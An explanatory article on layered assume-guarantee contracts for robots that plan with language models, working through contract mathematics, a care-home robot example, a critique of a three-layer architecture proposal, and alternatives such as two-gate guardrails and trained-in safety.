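# Layered assurance contracts for robots that plan with language models

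## Robots that plan with language models, and contracts between their parts

Layered assurance contracts are a proposed method for keeping a robot safe when a language model writes its plans. Several separate checks stand between the plan and the robot's motors. Each check has a contract that lists its assumptions and what it guarantees if they hold, and each check's guarantee supplies the next check's assumption. The method borrows from contract-based design, a branch of engineering mathematics that researchers developed in the 2000s, largely for cars and aircraft, so that parts from different suppliers would work together.

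### From a request to a movement

A language-model planner turns a spoken or written request into a sequence of robot actions, usually without controlling the motors directly. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), a review of the field, describes high-level task planning as the main use of large language models in robots. *OpenGo* (2026), a paper about a robot dog, gives a reason based on earlier systems: these models are most reliable with plans, ready-made skills or software interfaces, and less so with raw motor commands.

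The work therefore splits into a plan, a set of skills that the plan calls, and controllers that move the body. *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (Wang, Karnik and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical arrangement for a robot arm that sorts objects into a basket or onto a plate. The planner receives a description of the task, the objects' coordinates and a list of two permitted actions, picking up an object and placing an object at a location. It returns a sequence of these actions. A motion planner then converts each action into a path for the arm's joints and rejects any path on which the arm would hit something. Wang and colleagues had to supply the coordinates because the models they tested (GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, all well behind the models of late 2026) could not work out positions from pictures alone.

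Newer robots keep this division. The household robot in *Pixel* (2026) uses Gemini 3.5 Flash to pick skills from a fixed library, for example tidying the couch pillows and then fetching a snack. For each skill, the library contains the instruction to send to the lower-level software, and the model may not write its own. If any part of a request matches no skill, the planner rejects the whole request. In *ADM-Planner* (2026), a system for robots that drive around and handle objects, each step of the plan is a skill name with typed arguments. An ordinary program checks that the skill exists, that the arguments have the right types and that the robot can carry the load. A controller takes over navigation, collision avoidance and grip only after these checks pass. The robot commits to one skill at a time.

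Google sells a product with the same split. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, present a robot reasoning model that watches video and calls tools. According to 虎嗅网's *Google发布Gemini Robotics ER 2预览版，开放具身推理模型API* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, this model breaks up the task and judges progress, while a separate model sends the motor signals. The report also lists hallucinations and errors in spatial output among the preview version's weaknesses.

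This layering is not new. *Physical Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that robot software long consisted of a planner, a sequencer that dispatched the actions, and a controller. The older planners used a closed vocabulary, so the software only had to match an action such as "pick the red cup" to its skill. When a language model writes a plan in free-form sentences, no such vocabulary limits what the plan may contain. A fixed skill library like Pixel's restores the limit, but it's unclear how long designers will keep it. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) notes a growing body of work that puts general-purpose agents, many running on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable, in charge of robots.

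### Where each step can go wrong

Wang and colleagues give three reasons why a robot can't write a plan once and carry it out without checking. Language models don't always produce correct plans, a correct plan can fail when carried out, and the surroundings can change in the meantime.

A wrong plan may look harmless. Suppose someone asks the robot to check on a resident, and the model overlooks the rest period. The robot rolls into a bedroom in the early afternoon and wakes the person, even though every motor is working perfectly. A skill can also fail when the plan is good. For example, the gripper closes on a wet glass, which slips and spills water where people walk. George Pappas, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, gives a simple example of changed surroundings in Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026). Pouring hot water into a mug is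 fine, but not if someone's hand is in the way, even though the plan is worded identically in both situations.

A controller can also fail in a less obvious way, by degrading the perception it relies on. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (Damera, Matheu and Baras, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that locates people by combining a camera image with a laser scan. The image and the scan line up only while the robot turns slowly. If the controller turns the robot quickly, perhaps to follow its path more closely, it spoils the position estimate it needs to keep away from people. The robot can then pass too close to a worker, even though the controller may meet every requirement its designer was given and the perception software may meet its own. Testing the controller with an ideal stand-in for the perception software won't reveal the fault, because the stand-in works at any turning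 speed.

In that last case, no part is defective, but one part needs a condition that nobody told the other part's designer about. Contracts are meant to record such conditions.

### The care-home robot

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) develops its proposal on one example, a service robot in a home for elderly people. A caregiver tells the robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check each resident's hydration and wellbeing, bring water if needed, and avoid disturbing residents during their rest periods. The robot has a mobile base, a compliant arm (one that gives way a little when pushed) with six degrees of freedom, a depth camera and a laser scanner. It works indoors on two floors, among a moderate number of people. A language model turns the request into a plan of room visits, assessments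 and deliveries.

Because the request includes "if needed", nobody can know at planning time whether the robot will have to fetch water. A correct plan must therefore include a branch for fetching water, and a plan that only visits the three rooms is wrong. Bensalem and colleagues list two other kinds of bad plan, one that schedules a visit during rest hours without the caregiver's permission and one that takes the robot through a bathroom with its cameras running.

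The building also makes the task harder. Room 15 is off limits because of a clinical procedure, and the corridor to Room 12 is poorly lit. A resident walks into that corridor while the robot is on its way. Someone has moved the furniture in Room 18, and it now blocks the spot where the robot was going to deliver the water. The example is a thought experiment, but it is realistic enough, since according to Penn Engineering, robots with AI planners are already moving into homes and hospitals.

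### What a contract is

The maker of a robot's brake can't guarantee a stopping distance at every speed, so the guarantee comes with a condition. If the robot travels at 0.6 metres per second or less, it will roll no further than 0.3 metres after the order to stop. (The figures here and below are illustrative.) An assume-guarantee contract is a pair (A, G) that expresses this kind of conditional guarantee exactly.

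The assumption A and the guarantee G are both sets of behaviours. A behaviour is a record of the value of every variable at every moment of one complete run of the system. For the brake, we need only two numbers from each run, the highest speed the planner commands (v) and the distance the robot rolls after the order to stop (d). A is the set of runs with v ≤ 0.6, and G is the set of runs with d ≤ 0.3.

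A component, in this theory, is also just a set of runs, namely all those it can produce. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, define what it takes for a component M to implement a contract:

M ∩ A ⊆ G

Every run of M that meets the assumption must also meet the guarantee. With ¬A for the set of all runs outside A, an equivalent condition is

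M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A

so each behaviour of the component must lie either in G or outside A. The only run that can break the contract is one inside A and outside G: here, a run in which the robot goes at 0.6 or slower and still rolls more than 0.3 metres.

A component therefore does not have to meet its guarantee when its assumption is false. In the words of Damera and colleagues, it "owes nothing". Suppose the planner always commands 0.8 metres per second. Then no run of the brake lies in A, so M ∩ A is empty. The empty set is a subset of every set, so M ∩ A ⊆ G holds even if the brake never stops the robot. This is called vacuous satisfaction, which means that the component satisfies its contract only because its assumption is false.

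This definition makes sense as a rule about responsibility. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) describes contracts as a technical counterpart to the legal agreements between a manufacturer and its suppliers, and no supplier would accept liability for a brake that failed to stop a robot somebody else drove too fast. But the robot still hits the person standing in the corridor. The brake's compliance with its contract is evidence that the robot is safe only if somebody has also established that the assumption was true.

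The standard compatibility check is weaker than its name suggests. *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (Li, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2017) defines a contract as compatible when at least one environment meets its assumption, A, meaning that A is not empty. This rules out a brake that works at no speed, but it does not ensure that this robot's planner keeps to the speeds at which the brake works.

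### Replacing parts and joining them

Operations on contracts become simpler if we replace the guarantee G with G ∪ ¬A, which includes every run in which the assumption A fails. The result is the saturated form of the contract (Benveniste and colleagues call it canonical in the 2007 report). It has the same implementations as the original, because the definition of an implementation already uses G ∪ ¬A. For the brake, the saturated guarantee is "d ≤ 0.3 or v > 0.6".

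Refinement is the relation that allows an engineer to swap one part for another. A saturated contract (A₁, G₁) refines (A₂, G₂) when

A₁ ⊇ A₂ and G₁ ⊆ G₂

so it accepts at least the same surroundings and promises at least as much. A brake that works up to 0.6 metres per second refines a brake with the same stopping distance that works only up to 0.4. The stronger brake can go wherever the weaker one went, and the reverse swap is unsafe. The proof takes one line: a component that implements the stronger contract has all its runs in G₁, and therefore in G₂ as well.

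Composition gives the contract of two parts working together. For saturated contracts the formulas are

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

The combined guarantee requires both parts to meet their own guarantees. If the parts did not interact, the outside world would have to satisfy both assumptions, and A₁ ∩ A₂ would be enough. When they are connected, each part belongs to the other's environment, so one part's guarantee may already satisfy something the other assumes. The extra term means the outside world does not have to provide it. Current work still uses these definitions. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) states the same formulas for any number of parts and describes the result as the strongest contract that a system satisfies when its components each meet their own.

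### A planner and a brake

Now give the robot a planner whose contract has no assumption at all (A is the set of all runs) and the guarantee v ≤ 0.5. Join it to the brake that assumes v ≤ 0.6. The combined guarantee is

{v ≤ 0.5} ∩ {d ≤ 0.3 or v > 0.6} = {v ≤ 0.5 and d ≤ 0.3}

because no run has a top speed that is both at most 0.5 and above 0.6. The combined assumption is

{v ≤ 0.6} ∪ {v > 0.5 or d > 0.3} = all runs

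since every run at 0.6 or slower belongs to the set on the left and every faster run belongs to the set on the right. The planner and the brake together guarantee a stop within 0.3 metres and need nothing from anyone else.

Next, fit a cheaper brake that assumes v ≤ 0.4 and leave the planner alone. The guarantee turns into

{v ≤ 0.5} ∩ {d ≤ 0.3 or v > 0.4} = {v ≤ 0.4 and d ≤ 0.3} ∪ {0.4 < v ≤ 0.5}

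and the assumption into

{v ≤ 0.4} ∪ {v > 0.5}

In the band between 0.4 and 0.5 the stopping distance has dropped out, and any d will do. The new assumption excludes exactly that band, so somebody outside now has to keep the robot out of it. (The part with v > 0.5 makes no practical difference, because the planner's guarantee already excludes those speeds.) Three sample runs show how the brake fares under its contract in each case:

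| Top speed v (m/s) | Rolls on for d (m) | Brake that assumes v ≤ 0.6 | Brake that assumes v ≤ 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.2 | kept | kept |
| 0.45 | 0.2 | kept | kept vacuously |
| 0.45 | 1.0 | broken | kept vacuously |

The bottom row is the dangerous case, because the robot rolls a full metre and may hit the resident in the corridor. With the better brake, this is a breach of the brake's contract, and its maker is responsible. But with the cheaper brake nobody is in breach, because the planner has kept to 0.5 and the brake has satisfied its contract vacuously.

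An engineer can quickly catch the mistake before anything moves by checking whether the planner's guarantee implies the brake's assumption. The original pair passes because every speed up to 0.5 is also below 0.6. The new pair fails because the planner may choose a speed of 0.5, which is above the brake's limit of 0.4. The engineer must either lower the planner's limit to 0.4 or buy the better brake.

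Intersecting the guarantees without first saturating the contracts gives "v ≤ 0.5 and d ≤ 0.3" with either brake, so the combined guarantee no longer reflects the fault. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) avoids this error by building saturation into the formulas, which therefore also work on unsaturated contracts.

### Where contracts came from

According to the 2018 monograph by Benveniste and colleagues, contracts started in software with Floyd-Hoare logic, which describes a program by the conditions that hold before and after a command. Bertrand Meyer later popularised the idea among programmers as Design by Contract. Such conditions suit a program that runs one step at a time. Programs that run side by side can interfere with each other's variables, so researchers added assumptions about the interference. Describing machines that interact continuously with the physical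 world required a theory about whole behaviours, and work on that expanded rapidly in the 2000s, when Luca de Alfaro and Thomas Henzinger proposed their interface theories.

The pair (A, G) in the form used here comes from SPEEDS, a European research project on embedded systems. The 2007 report belongs to that project, and Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues published the theory in 2008 in *Multiple Viewpoint Contract-Based Specification and Design*. The work was motivated by a problem in industry. Car and aircraft manufacturers were buying whole subsystems from outside suppliers and finding errors late, when the parts were put together. The 2018 monograph cites a 2008 survey in which 63% of the integration, testing and verification tasks in the car industry ran late. It attributes much of the difficulty to hidden assumptions. A designer working on one part of a system relies on facts about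 the other parts without writing them down, so nobody can check them.

An example in the 2007 report raises a problem that also matters for robots. A monitoring unit supervises a control unit, and either can develop a fault. One contract describes normal operation and assumes that the control unit works. Another rules out a certain dangerous output and assumes that the monitoring unit works. The two combine into a single contract for the whole system, which assumes only that the units are never faulty at the same time. This is a much weaker assumption than that both units work, but the combined contract guarantees nothing if both fail at once.

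Bensalem and colleagues now want to apply this theory to robots with language-model planners (one of them, Dejan Nickovic, also co-wrote the 2018 monograph). They propose three layers, each with its own contract. The user layer, with contract (A_U, G_U), assumes that an authorised person made the request, and guarantees that the plan goes only to permitted places, handles its "ifs" correctly and breaks no policy or ethical rule. The operational layer, (A_O, G_O), assumes such a plan and guarantees that the robot acts only within its operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it has been certified to act. The functional layer, (A_F, G_F), assumes those conditions and guarantees that the robot hits nothing, keeps its forces within limits, and corrects itself or stops if something goes wrong. Bensalem and colleagues require that G_U implies A_O and that G_O implies A_F (they write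 Γ for G). This is the test that the planner passed with the 0.6 brake and failed with the 0.4 one. The guarantees in this test must be the plain ones, because a saturated G_U would also include every run in which an unauthorised person gave the order, and A_O need not hold in such a run. They let each guarantee hold with a certain probability instead of always, and they argue that at least three layers are needed because the facts that the checks need become available at three different times. Their position paper reports no experiments, so the support for their proposal comes from their argument and from results on other people's robots.

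## What each layer can know, and whether three layers are needed

Each layer takes time to run and needs its own certification, so designers have reason to want fewer. Bensalem and colleagues argue that three is the minimum, because a check can't use facts that don't exist when it runs.

### Three information sets

A run, in their notation, is a triple (p, w, x). Here p is the plan, w is the true state of the surroundings, and x is the record of the robot's states and motor commands from start to finish. Each layer answers for one claim about the run, which is either true or false:

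- Φ_U: the plan does what the user asked and breaks no rule.
- Φ_O: the surroundings are within the operational design domain (ODD).
- Φ_F: the motion stays within its physical limits.

A layer has to judge its claim from its information set, which is everything it can know at the moment it must decide. Each set includes the ones above it in this table:

| Set | When the layer has it | New information | Example from the care home |
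|---|---|---|---|
| I_U | before the robot observes anything | the request, the policies, the role of the person asking | this caregiver may send the robot to Room 12 |
| I_O | after sensing, before moving | sensor data, the world-state estimate, the limits of the ODD | the corridor to Room 12 is dim |
| I_F | during motion | the robot's states and motor commands | the robot is 0.8 metres from a resident and still rolling |

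A layer can certify a claim only if the information it has determines whether the claim is true. Mathematicians call such a claim measurable with respect to that information. To show that a claim is not measurable, it's enough to find two runs that look identical to the layer, one where the claim is true and one where it is false. The layer must give both runs the same verdict, so it gets one of them wrong.

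Bensalem and colleagues use two such pairs. In the first, the request, role and plan are the same, but the surroundings are within the ODD in only one run. For example, the corridor lights might work on Monday and fail on Tuesday. Nothing in I_U distinguishes the two days, so the user layer can't certify Φ_O. In the second pair, the plan and surroundings are the same, but one run goes smoothly and the other ends in a collision, for example because a wheel slips. Nothing in I_O distinguishes these runs before the robot moves, so the operational layer can't certify Φ_F.

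Such pairs exist only if the robot sometimes leaves its ODD and sometimes moves unsafely inside it. Bensalem and colleagues assume that both events have a probability above zero, which is slightly too weak. Suppose the robot left its ODD on every request from the night shift and never on a request from the day shift. The probability would be above zero, but the requester's role would determine Φ_O in advance. For the argument to work, the same information must sometimes accompany safe runs and sometimes unsafe ones. Any real care home would also meet this condition, so the gap doesn't matter in practice.

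A bigger difficulty is that measurability is all or nothing, while the guarantees in this architecture are probabilities. If the corridor is too dark on one day in a thousand, a user layer that always approves without checking it will be right 99.9% of the time, even though its information doesn't settle Φ_O. Bensalem and colleagues would answer that this figure comes from past conditions and becomes worthless once the building changes. That is a good reason to check the corridor, but it is a point about reliability that the pairs of runs alone don't establish.

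### What the sets leave out

The formal definition of the user layer's information is

I_U = σ(y, P_user, role)

where y is the request, P_user is the set of policies, and σ(…) stands for every yes-or-no question that the items in brackets settle. The plan p is missing. This matters because Φ_U is a claim about the plan, and Bensalem and colleagues themselves point out that a language model may write different plans for identical instructions. Imagine that the caregiver makes the same request twice. One plan includes the branch for fetching water and the other leaves it out. I_U is the same both times and Φ_U is not, so by the paper's own test the user layer can't certify the one claim it exists to certify.

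Leaving p out of I_U is probably an oversight, since the user layer inspects the plan elsewhere in the paper. Adding p fixes this, but it can also give the user layer information from observation, because some planners use sensor data to write their plans. The planner that Wang and colleagues tested, for example, received the coordinates of every object, so its plans contained some information from the sensors. The corridor example still holds, because the lights can fail after the planner has finished, but the first two sets are less clearly separated than the definitions suggest.

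The other two layers also lack information their claims depend on. The operational layer's information, I_O, contains an estimate of the world state but not the true state w. A dry floor and a wet one may produce the same sensor readings, so this layer can certify only that its estimate lies within the ODD. The functional layer has only the motion so far, but "no collision occurs" is a claim about the whole run. To prevent the next collision, it must predict the next second from a model of how the robot moves. Strictly speaking, none of the three claims is settled when its layer has to act, and each layer depends on estimates that can be wrong.

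### The three requirements

To get from information sets to a minimum number of layers, Bensalem and colleagues add three requirements, which they call desiderata:

- D1: A check must certify Φ_U before execution begins, using only information available before any observation of the world.
- D2: Φ_O depends on the real surroundings, so no check can certify it until the sensors have reported.
- D3: Φ_F depends on the actual motion, so no check can certify it until the robot is moving.

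They justify D1 on the grounds that physical actions usually can't be undone in the time a plan takes. If the robot has woken a resident, for example, cancelling the visit doesn't undo that. This supports checking before the robot acts, but D1 also requires a verdict before the robot observes anything, which irreversibility alone doesn't justify.

For D2 and D3, they consider two substitutes for waiting. A designer could predict the surroundings or the motion, but the prediction would only be as good as the model behind it. Or the designer could allow for the worst case, which they say would block nearly every useful plan. They give no figures for this, and it can't be true of every robot. A brake's guaranteed stopping distance is a worst-case limit worked out in advance, and the robot can still do its job. Their own operational layer also takes a worst-case measure when it lowers the speed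 limit in the dim corridor. A light, slow robot with padded arms might be safe in every room of the home without looking first, though a robot carrying hot tea probably wouldn't be.

Their main result, Proposition 1, is that any design with fewer than three separately certified stages either breaks one of these requirements or implicitly contains all three stages. They prove this by checking each of the three ways to merge two layers.

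### Case A: one check for the request and the surroundings

Suppose a single check covers both Φ_U and Φ_O. If it runs before the robot observes anything, it has no information about the surroundings and so breaks D2. If it waits for sensor data, Bensalem and colleagues say that it breaks D1, because the robot may already have started acting on a forbidden plan by the time the check finishes.

But a robot can look without moving. It can stand in its charging dock with its laser scanner on while the building reports which lights are out and which rooms are closed. One program checks the request, the plan and these reports together, and the motors stay off until it approves, so no forbidden plan can start. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gate that reads a description of the scene before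 the robot has a plan. The joint check prevents irreversible harm as well as the user layer does, and it breaks D1 only because D1 forbids observation.

The best defence of that ban is that observing can be an act that needs permission. To find out whether the resident in Room 12 is awake, the robot may have to open the door with its camera on, and the resident then loses some privacy whatever the check decides. The user layer's rule against running cameras in a bathroom addresses this kind of harm. So the robot needs permission before it makes some observations. But a laser scan of the dock invades nobody's privacy, so a check doesn't have to judge the entire request before the robot observes anything. A standing rule that keeps the camera off in private rooms would protect residents without anyone reading the plan, and the joint check could cover whatever that rule doesn't.

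There is also reason to judge the request and the surroundings together, because many rules about behaviour depend on what is happening nearby, such as whether someone's hand is over the mug. Bensalem and colleagues include social context and access rights in the ODD so that the operational layer can enforce such rules. This works, but it leaves the user layer with only the questions about appropriate behaviour that can be answered without observing the surroundings.

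A check at the dock also has a serious weakness. The robot can't see the rearranged furniture in Room 18 from there, so somebody has to check the surroundings again later. The three-layer design has the same weakness, which causes trouble in Case B.

### Case B: one check for the surroundings and the motion

Here a single controller decides, while the robot moves, whether the surroundings are within the ODD and how to keep the motion safe. Bensalem and colleagues object that the functional layer needs a stable assumption. They argue that if the decision about the surroundings depends on data that change at every control step, the assumption A_F keeps changing, and the link from G_O to A_F breaks. In their design, the operational layer decides whether the surroundings are within the ODD before the robot moves, and an auditor can read that decision afterwards.

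Their own appendix undermines this, because it has the operational layer check the plan both before and during execution. The guarantee G_O also includes entering a minimal risk condition, such as a planned stop, if the robot leaves its ODD, and we can only tell whether the layer has met this guarantee during the run. What the layer senses depends on where the robot has driven, so its later verdicts do too. If a verdict must be final before the robot moves, both the three-layer design and the merged one fail the test.

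Checkpoints could repair the argument. Bensalem and colleagues already let the operational layer set a horizon H, the longest the robot may act before the next checkpoint, although their proof does not use it. If each verdict is based on everything sensed up to one checkpoint and stays fixed until the next, the robot senses, decides and then moves within each interval, which is the order the theory needs. The functional layer then has a definite assumption for the next H seconds.

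The drawback is that a verdict can become false before the next checkpoint. With H at 10 seconds and a speed of 0.5 metres per second, the robot covers 5 metres on each verdict. If the corridor lights fail one second after a checkpoint, the functional layer operates on a false assumption for the next nine seconds, during which its contract guarantees nothing. A shorter H narrows the gap, but if H shrinks to a single control step, the verdict changes as often as it would in the merged design. The designer could instead let the operational layer withdraw a verdict early and stop the robot. This is safer and still gives the functional layer a clear instruction at every moment, but a merged controller that reads the light level and the distance to people at every step also has a clear instruction at every moment.

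So checkpoints make the three-layer design coherent without ruling out the merged one. Their advantage is mainly practical, because an auditor can review a few dozen verdicts from a morning's work much more easily than hundreds of thousands of control steps.

### Case C: one check for the request and the motion

In the last case, one component handles both Φ_U and Φ_F while the operational layer stays separate. The component has to check the request before the robot sets off and the motion while it is under way. Since it can't do both at once, it works in two phases, and Bensalem and colleagues conclude that it contains the boundary between the two layers after all. (The proof adds that this design leaves the surroundings unchecked, which contradicts the setup of the case.)

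The account of timing is correct, but the conclusion depends on the "in disguise" clause in Proposition 1. Under that clause, a single component that satisfies D1, D2 and D3 counts as three layers with hidden boundaries, and one that breaks any of them counts as a failure, so no working counterexample is possible. A designer can therefore conclude from the proposition that the checks must happen in stages, but not how many components should carry them out.

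Bensalem and colleagues also omit a two-stage design, although they say that their three cases cover all of them. Each case merges two whole layers, but a designer could instead remove the operational layer by splitting its work between the other two. A check before departure would cover the room closures and the lighting along with the request, and the motion controller would watch for later changes.

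### What the argument establishes

Bensalem and colleagues want to express the chance of a safe run as a product with one factor per layer. Each factor is that layer's success rate in the runs where the earlier layers succeeded. In Proposition 2, they argue that merging any two layers makes at least one factor undefined or impossible to estimate separately.

For Case A, they reason that a check without sensor data can't supply the operational factor because it can't record whether the surroundings were within the ODD. This confuses the check with the people who test it. An engineer can compare the log with the light readings after a run and do the counting. For Case B, they say that the functional factor is undefined because the verdict on the surroundings isn't fixed before the robot moves. But the factor is well defined as long as the condition has a probability above zero, even if the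 condition comes later in time. For example, we can ask how often it rained in the morning on days when it rained in the afternoon.

Their argument for Case C is better. If the component that approves plans also limits the motion, a single fault can disable both protections, and an auditor can't assess either one separately. A separate motion controller, with its own model of how the robot moves, avoids both problems. This is a good reason to build the two components independently, but it has little to do with what information each one receives.

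The rest of Proposition 2 nearly amounts to the claim that a design with two certified parts has two success rates. Their product is still the chance of a safe run, and the designer loses only the ability to tell which half of a merged check failed.

The title of the 2026 paper calls three layers "structurally required". Its appendix makes a weaker claim, that single-layer certification isn't impossible "under all conceivable definitions". The proof supports only the weaker claim, because it shows that a designer has to check in three stages if they accept D1, D2 and D3 in full. Without D1's ban on observation, the remaining argument justifies only two checks, one before the robot moves, because some harm is irreversible, and one during motion, because some dangers don't exist until then.

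### Two gates instead of three layers

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) have already proposed a design with two points of control in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*. They start from kinds of harm rather than the timing of information. Action safety covers physical constraints, such as collisions, joint limits and force. Decision safety covers whether an action makes sense in context, so that the robot doesn't, for example, put a soft toy on a hot stove. Human-centred safety covers whether people find the robot predictable and trustworthy over a long period.

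Two gates enforce all three. The decision gate screens plans for decision safety and human-centred safety, and it can block a plan, request a new one or prompt the user to clarify. The action gate adjusts or stops motor commands, regardless of who or what produced the plan. A separate monitoring layer tracks the robot's perception, planning and control, and sends risk estimates to both gates. The surroundings therefore have no gate of their own, but both gates receive information about them.

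Kim and colleagues give an example that fits this arrangement well. A robot is carrying a hot pan to the counter when a child walks towards its path. The monitoring layer marks a region around the child that the robot must not enter. The action gate keeps the robot 1.0 metre away, although 0.3 metres would be enough to avoid a collision, and the robot slows down and puts the pan somewhere further away. Under a fixed rule about hot objects near children, the decision gate would reject the plan and the robot would freeze holding the pan. The judgement that a hot pan is dangerous to a child is about meaning, but the robot can make it only once it is moving and has seen the child. In the three-layer design, an upper layer would have to send the functional layer a new limit during the run, and Bensalem and colleagues list adapting to such updates as an open problem.

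Human-centred safety may need more than three layers. Two runs can have the same motion and commands but leave one resident at ease and another frightened. If the robot's sensors don't pick up the difference, the three information sets aren't enough to determine whether a run was safe in this sense. Bensalem and colleagues accept a similar limit for groups of robots or software agents, where they would add a fourth information set for the messages between them. The minimum number of layers depends on which claims a designer wants to certify.

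Both designs need a plan to inspect, but some robots don't produce an explicit one. They use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into motor commands. For these robots, Kim and colleagues bypass the decision gate and rely on the action gate, which they acknowledge then enforces mainly physical safety. The user layer could still check who was asking and what they asked for, but not what the robot would do in response.

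### Dividing by the object under guard

In *Swiss Cheese Model for AI Safety*, a software engineering paper, Shamsujjoha, Lu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 32 studies of runtime guardrails for AI agents. They sorted the guardrails by the quality they protect (such as privacy or accuracy), the stage of processing, and the object they guard, such as goals, plans, tools, memory or knowledge bases. The review lists suitable responses for each object. For example, a guardrail can block, modify or validate a plan, or send it to a human, and it can isolate a suspect memory. The model is named after slices of cheese whose holes are in different places, so that one slice stops what slips through another. Shamsujjoha and colleagues did not test the resulting architecture in operation.

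Bensalem and colleagues call this work the closest forerunner of their own, but they object that it doesn't specify what information each guardrail has when it decides. The plan to visit Room 12 is the same at noon, when the corridor is bright, and at two o'clock, when the lights have failed. An engineer who reads only "validate the plan" can't tell which of these situations the approval covers, so the next component can't rely on it. The criticism is fair, but an engineer can easily address it by attaching a time and a list of inputs to every guardrail, without giving up the division by object.

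That division also makes the three layers' assumptions easier to see. The user layer depends on its policy database, which is part of I_U, being correct. If someone has tampered with the entry for Room 12, the layer will approve a forbidden visit and cannot detect the error. A designer who works through the objects one by one would at least ask who protects the database.

### Training safety into the model

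All these designs put the checks outside the model that plans or acts. The alternative is to train the model to behave safely on its own. Kim and colleagues trace this approach to the methods that improved chatbots' behavior, including training on human feedback and on written principles.

For robots, Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, provide a strong current example. They fine-tune vision-language-action models with the help of a safety critic, a second network that estimates whether the robot can still stay safe from where it is. The critic approximates the value

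V(s) = max over policies π of min over times t of γᵗ ℓ(s_t)

where ℓ(s_t) is the safety margin at time t, positive when the robot is safe and negative when it has broken a limit, and γ is a factor just below 1 that gives later moments less weight. V(s) is the worst margin the robot would meet if it acted as safely as possible from state s onwards. If it is zero or more, some way of staying safe still exists.

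The margins come from a separate vision-language model that scores each camera frame on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room the robot has to manoeuvre. During training, when the critic rates the robot's action as safe enough, the robot learns only to do its task better; otherwise, it learns only to get back to safety. The finished model runs without any external shield. Across five navigation and manipulation settings, it cut the total safety cost by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA, an earlier method that penalises unsafe behaviour throughout training, and raised the task success rate by 0.13.

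The argument from information sets doesn't apply to trained-in safety, because at every step the trained model has both the instruction and the latest camera image and can take both into account. Bensalem and colleagues show at most that certificates have to come in stages, which leaves open whether a robot without certificates could be safe enough. They call trained-in safety complementary to their contracts. They say it is an open question whether learning could replace the layers altogether, though they think the demands of certification make it unlikely.

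Training a robot this way is harder than training a chatbot. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, points out that feedback from physical trials is expensive and that a robot exploring unsafe behaviour can do physical damage. Simulation helps with both problems. For example, *SafeDojo* (2026) trains the robot's model on safety costs that a video world model predicts for the robot's actions, so the robot can learn from some accidents without causing them.

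A more basic objection is that nothing stops the robot when the training fails. *VLSA* (2025) makes this point about SafeVLA, which trades safety against reward and has no way to enforce a limit while the robot runs. Tayal and Nambi remove much of that trade-off, but the objection still applies. A 57% cut leaves 43% of the cost, and they report safety only as measured results because their critic learned from limited data and imperfect scores. Kim and colleagues add that even a well-trained model can encounter a situation unlike anything in its training, and that real-world data contain few of the catastrophic failures it most needs to learn from.

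This objection is strongest for the functional layer. A force limiter with its own model of the arm works no matter how badly the planner misunderstands the request. The objection is weaker for the user layer, because a program that judges whether a plan is appropriate may well be another language model. Kim and colleagues concede that models from different companies can share training data and design choices, and so make the same mistakes. An external check that relies on a language model may therefore approve a plan that the robot's own training failed to prevent.

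## The user layer: checking a plan against the request and the rules

The user layer checks the planner's output before the robot acts on it. Bensalem and colleagues describe what this layer should check but mostly leave open how to build the checks. Other research groups have built parts of such a layer for robots, and a system called SafeGate implements the most of it.

### What goes in and what comes out

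The layer receives the request, a database of policies and some context, including the role of the person asking. It also has to read the plan, although Bensalem and colleagues leave the plan out of their formula here too. It then runs four checks:

- Authorisation: may this person give the robot this order?
- Fidelity: does the plan do what the person asked for, no less and no more?
- Rules: does it follow the home's policies and any standards that apply?
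- Ethics: does it respect limits such as a ban on cameras in private spaces?

The layer also searches the request for warning signs, such as private health information, and tests whether the plan is well formed and feasible. If the planner can fix a fault, the layer sends the plan back with guidance. Each request ends with a verdict of ok, clarify or deny.

The user layer passes an approved plan to the next layer with caps and zones, which it works out from the person's role and the ethical rules. A zone can be a place, a period of time or a kind of task. In the care home, the user layer might cap the robot's speed at 0.5 metres per second in residents' rooms and close all bedrooms during rest hours. Lower layers may tighten these limits but not relax them.

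The layer's contract (A_U, G_U) has a gap because A_U includes the assumption that the request is authorised, which the layer is also supposed to check. Suppose a visitor orders the robot into Room 12 and the layer wrongly approves. A_U is false in that run, so the layer satisfies its contract vacuously. Authorisation is therefore the one check the guarantee doesn't cover. A designer could fix this by moving authorisation into G_U and assuming something weaker, for example that the login system identifies people correctly.

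G_U also covers only the plans that the layer lets through, so a layer that denied every request would satisfy it. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that their architecture certifies safety but not usefulness, so any test of a user layer should also count the harmless requests it refuses.

### Four plans to reject

Suppose the rest period runs from 13:00 to 14:30 and the caregiver gives the instruction at 12:15. In a good plan, the robot visits Rooms 12 and 15 before 13:00, waits, and visits Room 18 at 14:35. In each room it asks how the resident is feeling, checks the water jug and fetches water if the jug is low. The layer approves this plan, including the visit to Room 15, because it has no information about the clinical procedure there.

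Small changes make the plan unacceptable. The last three examples below are the bad plans that Bensalem and colleagues list, with illustrative times and responses added.

| What is different | Check that fails | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| A visitor gave the order | Authorisation | Deny |
| The plan has no step for fetching water | Fidelity | Send it back to the planner |
| The robot enters Room 18 at 13:30 | Rules | Ask the caregiver whether to make an exception |
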